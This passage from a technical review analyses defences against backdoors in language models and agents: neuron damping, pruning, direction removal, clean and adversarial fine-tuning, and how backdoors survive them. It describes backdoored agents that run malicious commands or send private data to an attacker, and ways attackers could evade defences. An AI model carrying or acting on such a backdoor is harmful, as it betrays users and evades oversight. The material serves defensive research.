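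Li and colleagues set η between 1 and 1.5 and λ to 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. With η at 1 and λ at 0.25, a neuron whose activation rises from 4 to 5.5 qualifies. Fine-pruning would delete this neuron among the last because it is very active on ordinary requests. A neuron that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 does not qualify because the change is too small. A neuron that falls from 5 to 0.5 does not qualify either, and damping could not reactivate it anyway.

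DeCNIP applies these rules separately to the outputs of the three weight matrices in each MLP layer, which compute the gate g, the value u and the layer's final output. For the gate, it uses only the over-activation rule. The closest thing in a transformer to a dormant backdoor neuron is one whose gate is closed on ordinary text and opens for the trigger. Its average gate activation goes from negative to positive, so it is sign-flipped but not over-activated, and DeCNIP does not select it based on the gate, though it may still select it based on u.

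DeCNIP damped 0.04% to 0.13% of the neurons in total, depending on the model and the attack. Li and colleagues tested it against four attacks on each of five models, using 712 harmful requests not used in the search. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier judged the answer unsafe and another judged that it followed the request, so gibberish did not count. The table gives the average ASR over the four attacks. The last column gives the average share of problems solved in HumanEval, a programming test, over all models and attacks.

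| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Mean ASR | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.1% | 30.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 52% |
| Ordinary pruning | 20.9% | 37.0% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27% |
| Head pruning by gradient | 28.0% | 50.1% | 13.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 16% |
| PURE | 20.9% | 58.9% | 14.4% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 31.8% | 11% |
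| Quantisation | 70.7% | 55.2% | 12.7% | 55.7% | 67.0% | 52.3% | 50% |
| CROW | 52.4% | 56.9% | 17.6% | 48.8% | 47.3% | 44.6% | 50% |
| CleanGen | 39.3% | 55.3% | 6.9% | 37.9% | 50.1% | 37.9% | 51% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 54.1% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 22.6% | 32% |
| DeCNIP, substitute triggers | 9.4% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 51% |
| DeCNIP, original triggers | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 51% |

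Ordinary pruning here is a method for making models smaller. PURE, an older method, prunes attention heads and evens out attention. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. CROW trains the model to process inputs more consistently from layer to layer, and CleanGen screens tokens as the model generates them.

DeCNIP reduced the mean ASR for the original triggers, which matter most to a defender, to 2.5%. The 2.9% mean for substitute triggers is probably slightly too low, because Li and colleagues' detailed results give a higher average for Qwen3 (2.1% instead of 0.01%) and a slightly higher one for Llama-3.1. Using those averages raises the mean to about 3.3%, which does not change the ranking.

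On Gemma, safety fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 2.1%, lower than DeCNIP's 4.4% for substitute triggers but higher than its 0.3% for original triggers. On Qwen2.5, safety fine-tuning achieved a low attack success rate partly by ruining the model, whose coding score fell from 74.8% to 0.4%. Ordinary pruning did similar damage to Llama-3.1, cutting its coding score from 49.0% to 2.2%.

The two head-pruning methods did the most damage overall, but Li and colleagues had to adapt them, since they were designed for classifiers, to models that write text. The coding score is a better guide to the damage than the general instruction-following score. For PURE, 12 of the 20 instruction-following scores match those for quantisation to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

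### Damping is not the same as deleting

There is some confusion about how strongly DeCNIP damped the neurons. Li and colleagues list a factor of 0.01 in their table of settings but call 0.1 the default in the text. The experiment in which they vary the factor nearly settles the matter. These are the results for one of the four attacks:

| Damping factor α | ASR, Llama-3.1 | Coding, Llama-3.1 | ASR, Qwen3 | Coding, Qwen3 |
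|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 0.14% | 0.49% | 0.42% | 0.85% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 4.51% | 2.36% | 1.34% |
| 0.1 | 0.97% | 47.92% | 4.72% | 79.34% |
| 0.25 | 1.81% | 48.52% | 41.67% | 79.51% |
| 0.5 | 15.28% | 48.76% | 68.47% | 80.24% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.53% | 48.90% | 78.47% | 80.98% |

The factor of 0.01 is almost certainly a mistake. The figures for 0.1 match the main results for this attack, and a factor of 0.01 would have destroyed the model's coding ability, which is intact in the main results.

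Deleting the neurons that respond most to the trigger, about 0.1% of the total, leaves both Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 almost unable to write code. These neurons are therefore also vital to ordinary work, and strict pruning fails for the same reason it failed against shared neurons in image networks. DeCNIP succeeds because, within a certain range, the weakened neurons can still do their ordinary work but no longer produce the payload. That range is wide on Llama-3.1, but on Qwen3, raising the factor from 0.1 to 0.25 brings ASR back to 42%.

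### How much the defender has to know

Li and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the trigger. But in their experiments they counted a string as a substitute only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's, and a defender cannot calculate that threshold without knowing the trigger. A defender could choose a fixed success rate instead, but the published results do not show how well this works.

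It is also unclear whether the search finds the backdoor at all. Adding a meaningless string of tokens to a harmful request, a kind of jailbreak, can make many language models answer it, whether or not they have a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, tested three searches of this type. None recovered the planted trigger, and all found general jailbreaks instead. The strings that DeCNIP found were mostly garbled too, and Li and colleagues do not report running the search on models without a backdoor.

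This matters more for detection than for removal. Damping neurons that responded to the substitutes also disabled the original triggers, so the two probably share some neurons, or else damping makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general. Either would help a defender. But a successful search would not be evidence that someone had tampered with the model.

The defender also has to guess the payload. DeCNIP looks for strings that make a model treat harmful requests as harmless, which was the purpose of all four attacks in the tests. It is not designed to find the backdoor in the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues, where the request is harmless.

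DeCNIP was also not tested against an adaptive attacker. All four attacks predate it, and none was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the selection rules might spread the backdoor over many neurons so that no single activation changes by more than η, much as Grond does in image networks. Until someone tests this, the low ASRs apply only to attackers who are unaware of the defence.

### Pruning half the model

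Hughes and colleagues used pruning to test whether a backdoor takes up less of a language model than the model's general abilities do. They expected it would, because a model learns general skills from vast and varied data, and many parts of the network contribute to each skill. A backdoor comes from short, narrow fine-tuning, which might create only a small circuit. If so, damage to the network should disable the backdoor before it disables the general skills.

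They pruned 10%, 50% or 90% of the attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights. For individual weights, they compared deleting at random with deleting the smallest, chosen either across the whole model or layer by layer. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. One group of models had a backdoor that suppresses refusals, and the other had a sentiment-steering backdoor, which makes the model answer ordinary questions in a gloomy, exaggeratedly negative tone.

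At 50% sparsity, pruning heads cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and pruning MLP layers cut it to 7%, while the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. Pruning individual weights across the full model cut ASR to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 0.30. In the sentiment models, pruning heads or MLP layers cut ASR from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal backdoors, unlike sentiment backdoors, are more localised than general ability.

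The 75% flatters the pruned models, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing scores 0.25. A fairer measure is the share of the score above chance that survives. For the sentiment models this is

(0.44 − 0.25) ÷ (0.58 − 0.25) ≈ 58%

| Backdoor and what was pruned, at 50% sparsity | Share of ASR left | Share of above-chance MMLU left |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attention heads | 48% | about 56% |
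| Refusal, MLP layers | 33% | about 56% |
| Refusal, individual weights | 10% | about 15% |
| Sentiment, heads or MLP layers | 57% | about 58% |

On this measure, only pruning the MLP layers clearly weakened the refusal backdoor faster than general ability. The differences are small for pruning attention heads and individual weights, and the published figures are rounded averages over many models, including some in which the backdoor barely worked before pruning.

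A lower ASR on the refusal attack could also reflect damage to the model rather than removal of the backdoor. The attack counts as a success only if the model carries out the harmful request, which takes a coherent answer of some length, while an MMLU question takes one letter. A damaged model may lose the ability to write a useful answer before it loses the ability to choose between four options, and its ASR would then fall even if the trigger still suppressed refusals. Counting how often the pruned models refused triggered requests would separate the two explanations.

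At 90% sparsity, the ASR of the sentiment backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, although MMLU accuracy had dropped to chance. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persisted and in some cases grew stronger, but it is at least as likely that the judge was scoring broken text. The benchmark's sentiment judge is another language model, which answers yes or no to whether a response is strongly negative instead of calm, neutral or professional. Its instructions do not mention coherence, so it has no separate verdict for nonsensical responses.

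A simple check would be to give the same judge the output of equally pruned models without a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained such models for the benchmark but do not report this comparison. If the judge also classified most of these models' output as negative, the backdoor would not be the cause of the rise.

### Neurons or directions

The evidence so far suggests that a backdoor is easiest to localise when its payload is a choice between two things the model can already do. A chatbot can already answer or refuse a request, so a trigger only has to change which one it does. A few neurons may be enough for that, and DeCNIP's results fit this explanation. Sentiment steering has to influence word choice throughout the answer, so it probably uses more of the components that produce ordinary text. This is a conjecture from two kinds of payload, and the ToxScreen results support it only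 weakly.

Even when a backdoor has a simple effect, single neurons may be the wrong place to look for it. The activations in a layer form a long vector, and the trigger may shift that vector in one direction by changing many neurons slightly. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and the trigger causes a shift of length 10, spread evenly over all of them. Each neuron changes by

10 ÷ √10,000 = 0.1

which is far below DeCNIP's threshold of at least 1. Deleting ten of the neurons would reduce the length of the shift only from 10 to 9.995. But if the defender knows the direction v, a vector of length 1, then replacing the activations a with

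a′ = a − (a · v)v

removes the whole shift and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. A neuron is just the special case in which v has a single non-zero entry.

Kumar presents evidence that a backdoor can take this form. He trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code that is open to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. He then analysed its activations with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and describe each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. One type learned from the activations of the original and the backdoored model side by side. The other learned only from the difference between them:

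Δa = a_backdoored − a_original

Kumar scored each direction from 0 to 1 by how well it separated triggered prompts from the rest. In a middle layer, the best direction learned from the differences scored 0.40, and the best one learned from the paired activations scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because a direction counted as active on only the top 5% of prompts. Since 20% of the prompts had the trigger, even a perfect direction could flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts. Kumar acknowledges that this threshold also partly explains the perfect precision he reports.

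Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as directional shifts and not as sparse features. The experiment supports the claim about directional shifts for one small model and one backdoor. It does not show that single neurons would have done worse, because he tested only two kinds of autoencoder. He also did not remove the direction to see whether the payload disappeared. A defender would need the original model to compute the difference, and someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have it.

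ToxScreen also suggests that meaning matters more than particular tokens. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to produce a payload in response to various phrases for Joe Biden. Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the poisoned data, also triggered the payload up to 97% of the time. The model had learned a trigger something like "prominent American politician". This is easier to explain if the trigger is a direction that related names share than if it is a neuron that detects one phrase.

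Finding a backdoor's direction without the trigger is still hard. Hughes and colleagues report that it often differs from the direction that represents the unwanted behaviour, such as the one that separates refusals from compliance, so defenders can't reliably use that direction instead. Removing a direction can also do harm if the model also uses it for ordinary inputs, just as deleting a shared neuron does. For backdoors that spread over many neurons, a direction is probably a better unit to remove than a neuron, but a defender has to find it first, and the most convincing demonstration so far needed a copy of the model from before the attack.

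## Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

A developer who cannot find the backdoor's neurons or direction might still try to erase it by training further on clean data. This training cannot change neurons that stay silent on clean data. Many backdoors use components that clean data activates, and whether training weakens those components depends on the direction of the clean gradient.

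### The effect of one training step

Let L_clean be the loss on clean data, and let L_bd, the backdoor loss, be the average of −log(probability of the payload) over triggered inputs. The lower the backdoor loss, the more reliably the trigger works. The gradients of the two losses with respect to all the weights θ are g_clean and g_bd. One step of clean training with step size e changes the weights to

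θ′ = θ − e g_clean

A small change in the weights changes a loss by roughly the inner product of its gradient and that change (a first-order Taylor expansion), so

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) + g_bd · (θ′ − θ) = L_bd(θ) − e (g_bd · g_clean)

The inner product equals ‖g_bd‖ × ‖g_clean‖ × cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. Suppose the norms are 2 and 3 and the step size is 0.01:

| cos φ | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
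|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.006 | Weaker |
| 0 | 0 | None |
| +0.1 | −0.006 | Stronger |

In the last row, clean training strengthens the backdoor although no training example contains the trigger.

A silent neuron is a special case, because g_clean is zero for all its weights and they add nothing to the inner product. The same thing can happen when every neuron is active. In a layer that computes Wx, the gradient for one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A step on that example changes the layer's response to an input direction v by

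(W′ − W)v = −e δ (x · v)

If no clean input has a component along v, clean training never changes how the layer responds to v. This protects a backdoor that relies on v from clean training, just as inactivity protects a dormant neuron.

Zhan and colleagues use the one-step formula to define two properties of a backdoored model. Backdoor strength is −log(L_bd + a tiny constant), so it is high when the backdoor loss starts low. The backdoors in their three coding agents had strengths of 9.5 to 10.9, which correspond to payload probabilities above 99.99%. Gradient compatibility is the inner product divided by the norm of the backdoor gradient:

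C = (g_bd · g_clean) ÷ ‖g_bd‖ = ‖g_clean‖ cos φ

In the example above, C is −0.3, 0 or +0.3. A positive value favours the backdoor. The three agents had negative values before clean training (−0.121, −0.079 and −0.135), so a first clean step should have weakened each backdoor slightly.

Multiplying this change by the number of steps gives a meaningless result. Over 3,000 steps, a change of +0.006 in the backdoor loss would become +18, which would cut the probability of the payload to about one in 66 million. With the opposite sign, the loss would fall by 18, which is impossible because it starts near zero and cannot go below it.

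The inner product has to be calculated afresh at every step, because both gradients change. The clean gradient shrinks as the model fits the clean data. The backdoor gradient is tiny while the payload is almost certain and grows as the backdoor weakens, so a strong backdoor may erode slowly at first and faster later. Curvature also matters. The next term in the expansion is

½ e² × g_cleanᵀ H g_clean

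where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. If the curvature along the clean gradient is 10, this term adds 0.0045 per step in the example, so the backdoor weakens even when the cosine is zero. Moreover, language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight, so the actual step does not point exactly along −g_clean.

A result from Zhan and colleagues fits the idea that the gradient on clean data shrinks. Another 3,100 updates on the same clean data lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. When they instead trained a checkpoint from near the end of that run on fresh data, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. Novelty may not be the whole reason, because the fresh examples were failed attempts at tasks, whereas the original ones were successful.

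### Three explanations

The first of three common explanations for why a backdoor survives clean training is that the backdoor's weights receive no gradient from clean data. If so, a larger learning rate should make no difference, because the updates to those weights would still be zero.

The second explanation, the unopposed backdoor, is that the weights do receive a gradient, but it does not point in a direction that weakens the backdoor. In that case, the weights should move while the attack success rate stays high. Different clean data might help by changing the gradient's direction, and larger steps might help because of the loss's curvature.

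The third explanation is that clean data and safety data never contain the trigger. Two models that behave identically on those data therefore have the same loss, even if only one has a backdoor. If this is right, whether the backdoor survives should depend on incidental matters such as the starting weights and the learning rate. Only training on triggered examples with correct answers would remove it reliably.

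These explanations are compatible. All clean training lacks triggered examples, and the other two explanations describe what may happen to the weights as a result. But missing examples do not guarantee that a backdoor survives. In the first toy network, fine-tuning on clean data could disable the trigger by lowering the constant in the score for class C.

### What the image studies found

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, argued that earlier defenders had used the wrong learning rate. They gave the defender a clean version of the whole training set. At 0.0001, the small learning rate used to train the network, the Blended attack still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 passes through CIFAR-10. At 0.001, the triggers gradually stopped working over 100 passes. At 0.1, one pass was enough, but clean accuracy fell.

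Their solution, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high peak to remove the backdoor, then lowers it to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 99.7% to 8.2%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%.

The missing gradient cannot easily explain this result, unless large changes elsewhere in the network activated the silent neurons. It does explain another of their experiments, which used a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into vectors for a separate classifier. When they froze the encoder and trained only the classifier, the encoder received no gradient and ASR was 99.8%. When they trained the encoder too, ASR fell to 12.7% within one pass.

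The paper's title overstates how well the method works for a defender with little data. With a tenth of the clean data and a peak learning rate of 0.1, the Blended attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8% on CIFAR-100. Raising the peak to 0.3 reduced this to 0.4%, but on CIFAR-10 the same increase lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A defender cannot measure ASR, so they would not know which peak to choose.

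In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network containing the Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 5% of the clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed. In the first batch, the gradients were small for all 512 neurons, and they were no larger or smaller for trigger-sensitive neurons than for the rest.

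This suggests that all neurons receive little gradient because the network already fits the clean data, not that backdoor neurons are unusual in this respect. The experiment measured only the size of the gradients, so it cannot show whether they opposed the backdoor. The pattern also does not hold for every network. Zhou and colleagues found that backdoor neurons in speech networks received larger gradients from clean data.

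The defence that Zhu and colleagues proposed, FT-SAM, creates a larger gradient by moving the weights before calculating it. They had noticed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. Each step works as follows:

1. Find the small change to the weights that most increases the clean loss, allowing larger changes to larger weights.
2. Calculate the clean gradient at the changed weights.
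3. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient there.

In FT-SAM's first step, the change to weight wᵢ is proportional to wᵢ² × ∂L/∂wᵢ. If two weights have the same gradient but one is four times as large, the larger one changes sixteen times as much. This scaling makes the later gradient largest on the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and their weights shrink. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 38.81% after plain fine-tuning and 2.47% after FT-SAM, with clean accuracy at about 92% in both cases.

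FT-SAM is less effective when backdoor neurons do not have unusually large weights. Grond, an attack by Xu, Liu and colleagues, reduces the weights of backdoor neurons during training, which helps explain why it survived FT-SAM. FT-SAM also has trouble when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. In tests by Min and colleagues with at most 5% poisoned data, a simplified version of FT-SAM left an average ASR of 22.09% on CIFAR-10.

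When only a small share of the training images is poisoned, the activations that enter the last layer do not clearly separate triggered images from clean ones. Min and colleagues therefore retrained different parts of the network to test how much these activations must change to remove the backdoor. The table gives averages over four attacks that poisoned 1% or 0.5% of the training images.

| What they retrained | ASR | Clean accuracy |
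|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.94% | 94.68% |
| The last layer only | 90.91% | 94.35% |
| The whole network | 74.36% | 92.61% |
| The whole network, with a new random last layer | 52.60% | 93.64% |
| Everything except a new random last layer, which stayed fixed | 15.11% | 91.81% |

With a new last layer and only clean data for retraining, the network still assigned more than half of triggered images to the attacker's target class. If the earlier layers produce much the same activations for triggered images as for clean images of that class, a new last layer that learns to recognise the class will assign both to it. The loss is computed only on clean images, so it does not penalise the network for treating the two alike.

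Their method, feature-shift tuning (FST), adds a reason to move away from the old solution. It starts from a new last layer with weights w and minimises

L_clean + α (w · w_old), with the length of w fixed at that of w_old

where w_old is the original last layer and α sets the size of the penalty. The network must still fit the clean data, but with a last layer that points in a different direction, which forces the earlier layers to change as well. Over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 87.81% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. The defender needed only 2% of the training data and ten passes. This is good evidence for the missing-examples explanation, because the penalty contains no information about the trigger and only changes which of many well-fitting networks training selects.

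But a network can have a low ASR after such training and still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained defended networks on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Networks repaired with FST, which uses clean data and a penalty, regained about 85 points of ASR on average. When the defender had instead trained on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which clean data lacks, ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22% in one typical set of tests.

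### Which weights move in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W fixed and trains a small update:

W′ = W + sBA

In the LoRA update, B and A are narrow matrices and s sets the scale. LoRA often leaves a backdoor in place where full fine-tuning would weaken it. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that this happens mainly because the update is too weak and points in the wrong directions, though many researchers blame the narrow matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. In every layer of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, this value was far lower for the LoRA update than for the original weights.

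Luong and Chen distinguish two ways in which an update could stop a backdoor. It could cancel the weights that respond to the trigger, which is difficult without knowing the trigger. Or it could strengthen the correct answer until it outweighs the payload. For a linear classifier, they calculate that the correct answer wins once s exceeds

s* = [b ÷ (c − r)] × (σ_W ÷ σ_BA)

Here σ_W and σ_BA are the largest singular values of the original weights and the update. The other quantities are fractions of the largest possible effect: b is the pull of the original weights towards the attacker's class on a triggered input, c is the pull of the update towards the correct class on a clean input, and r is the most the trigger can change the update's pull. If b = 0.3, c = 0.5, r = 0.2, σ_W = 20 and σ_BA = 0.5, then s* is 40, whereas LoRA's scale is often about 2.

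The formula needs a correction. Luong and Chen assume only that the backdoor's pull is at least b, but a stronger pull would need a larger s, so the guarantee holds only if b is the actual pull or an upper limit on it. This doesn't change their main point. They also found that a poisoned BERT model trained on one set of reviews already classified 86% of a second set correctly before any fine-tuning on it. The model therefore had little left to learn from clean training, much like the image network of Zhu and colleagues.

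More direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning of an adapter, the component that passes image information to the language model. For all six attacks, most of the main directions of change in the poisoned update were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction reduced ASR to about zero.

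Four existing defences, including clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning, left at least 93% of the update's squared size along such directions. The formula for a layer's response predicts this if clean inputs have almost no component along them. The attack may still fail after clean training, because the payload also needs other directions. When only the unusual direction remained, the attack success rate was low.

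Traces of a trigger can also survive in the weights of text models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. After the early layers used to compute the statistic were retrained on clean data, it still ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in 10 of 12 models. The trigger may no longer have worked in those models, but clean training had evidently not erased the association from the weights.

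### When adversarial training misses the trigger

The search in adversarial training might supply the missing examples. If it finds the trigger, the next training step is unlearning, which works well in the image experiments. But a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences. The search can use gradients to avoid trying them all, but only if partial versions of the trigger already make the payload more likely. Otherwise it is liable to find ordinary jailbreaks, as in the ToxScreen tests.

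Finding partial versions can have an awkward result. Suppose a trigger has four words, z of them are present, and the model's log-odds of producing the payload are

6 × ReLU(z − 2) + 4 × ReLU(z − 3) − 5

The first neuron activates when a prompt contains three or four of the words, and the second only when it contains all four. A search finds prompts with three of the words, and training teaches the model to respond normally to them. The weight of 6 and the constant of −5 receive equal gradients and decrease together. The second neuron outputs zero on these prompts, so its weight of 4 does not change.

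| Stage | First weight | Constant | Payload probability, three words | Payload probability, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | −5 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| After some training | 4 | −7 | 5% | 99% |
| After much more training | 2 | −9 | 0.1% | 27% |

After some training, the model is better at telling the real trigger from near misses, so a tester who tries near misses would think the backdoor was almost gone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that adversarial training may improve a model's recognition of the trigger instead of removing the backdoor behaviour.

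The last row of the table is one objection. Sharper recognition may be temporary, because the real trigger shares some weights with the near misses, so continued training weakens it too. But progress slows as the payload becomes less likely on the near misses, because the gradient shrinks with that probability. Another objection is that the search can go beyond text. A disturbance inside the network could activate the second neuron directly and give its weight a gradient, even if nobody finds the four words.

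A model can also recognise a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues took agents with a known backdoor and trained them to acknowledge its trigger but refuse the harmful action. All three models tested still recognised the trigger 100% of the time but almost never took the action.

They also tried removing an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then unlearning it. The original backdoor ended with an ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 cases where the agents learned to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where they learned to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse. Unlearning doesn't account for all of these removals, because planting the second backdoor had already erased about 56% of the originals across the wider set of experiments. Still, training on a different trigger often disabled the original backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with the view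 that adversarial training must find the exact trigger to help at all.

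## How much backdoor behaviour survives later training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had deliberately trained into language models could survive later safety training, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The finding doesn't show that such behaviour arises without deliberate training, or that backdoors usually survive. In later experiments, attack success rates (ASRs) after further training range from 0% to 100%.

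### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues put their three backdoored coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 30B), through training that a developer might use. They first fine-tuned each agent on 5,000 successful attempts at programming tasks. This took 3,000 updates of eight examples each, or almost five passes through the data. They then gave the agents 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a separate set of 1,600 tasks. Neither the fine-tuning data nor the test included the tasks used to plant the backdoor.

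The test used 100 unfinished coding sessions that contained the trigger. The agent continued each session once, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent issued the exact malicious command. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the session. In a second test, it appeared at the earliest possible point, so the agent had little session history before it.

| Agent | ASR before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after fine-tuning | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
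|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each one-point change in the main test comes from a single session, so it isn't evidence of a real effect.

The rise from 6% to 12% on the 30B agent, six more successes in 100 sessions, is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. If the two results came from independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time without any real change. Both tests used the same sessions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. In the case that most favours a real increase, the six sessions that succeeded earlier did so again, and six more succeeded for the first time. The probability that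 six chance changes all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. But the table contains six such comparisons, and one of them could easily look this unusual by chance.

The rise was larger in an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently. In that version, the 7B agent's ASR with an early trigger went from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. Sampling error in the test is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap, but Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the rise would recur if they repeated the training.

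Reinforcement learning may have removed so little of the backdoor behaviour more because of the settings than because of the method. The kind of optimiser used here moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. Reinforcement learning used at most a hundredth of the learning rate for fine-tuning and a twentieth as many steps, so the weights may have moved some 2,000 times less. It also had little effect on ordinary work. The 7B agent went from solving 20 of 300 repair tasks to 27, and the 30B agent went from 16 to 14.

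### Strength and compatibility

All three backdoors had an ASR of 100% before clean training, so initial ASR could not predict which would survive best. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested the two properties from their first-order analysis, backdoor strength and gradient compatibility. Backdoor strength is high when the model is almost certain of the payload, and gradient compatibility is positive when a step of clean training should reinforce the backdoor.

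They made variants of one backdoored agent that differed mainly in either backdoor strength or compatibility, and fine-tuned each on the same clean data at least twice. In the strength test, compatibility stayed close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008). After fine-tuning, the weakest variants had an ASR of 23%, while the strongest had up to 95%. To test compatibility, they compared variants within two groups, one with strengths between 12.8 and 13.0 and the other between 14.5 and 14.8. In both groups, ASR generally rose with compatibility, with some reversals.

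The range from 23% to 95% is large enough to show that strength matters. A strength of 13 corresponds to a backdoor loss of about two in a million, so even the weaker group gave the payload a probability of almost 1. Ordinary testing with the trigger would therefore show no difference between the groups. The evidence that compatibility matters is less clear, because of the reversals and because the adjustments that changed one property also changed other things about the model.

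The ordinary agents fit the same pattern. The 7B agent had the strongest backdoor and the compatibility closest to zero, and it kept the highest ASR in the main test, but with only three agents this could be coincidence. A version that Zhan and colleagues hardened before release survived far better, with final ASRs of 22%, 76% and 36% on the 3B, 7B and 30B agents.

Whether the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger also matters. Two experimental variants of the 7B agent produced the payload on 99% and 87% of clean inputs, and both lost the backdoor entirely within the first pass through the clean data. Their compatibility was negative (−0.058 and −0.508), but that alone doesn't explain the first variant's loss, because the ordinary 7B agent had a lower compatibility of −0.079 and still kept 20%. The first variant's backdoor was somewhat weaker, which may have contributed, but more likely,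 clean training corrected the payload directly because the model was producing it on the same inputs for which the training data supplied a better response.

The ordinary backdoor also survived fine-tuning better with the earlier division of the data, in which some tasks could appear in more than one set. In the tests of strength and compatibility, which used that division, it kept 40% on the 7B agent and 49% on the 3B agent, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The training procedure was the same. Only two complete sessions appeared both in the data that planted the backdoor and in the developer's data, so exact duplicates are very unlikely to explain the gap. Similar tasks might, but the experiment did not test their effect separately.

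### Agents that kept almost the whole backdoor

Clean training had much less effect in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested agents on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service where an agent looks up and changes orders or bookings, and on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The trigger was innocuous-looking text in a customer record or hidden in a web page, and it made the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

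Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data. The poisoning rate was 50% for the customer service model and 25% for the web agent. They fine-tuned the customer service model on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks used in the test. The rest were general examples of software tool use. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For the web agent, they used clean data from the same source as the original training data, which should have given the model the best chance to relearn normal behaviour in familiar situations. Its attack success rate stayed at 100%, even after thousands of examples.

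They tested reinforcement learning separately, on a customer service agent with a 5% poisoning rate that had not gone through clean fine-tuning. The agent practised on 200 tasks without the trigger and received a reward only for completing a task. After three passes, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training clearly changed the agent's behaviour, so small updates are a less convincing explanation for the backdoor's survival here than they are for the coding agents.

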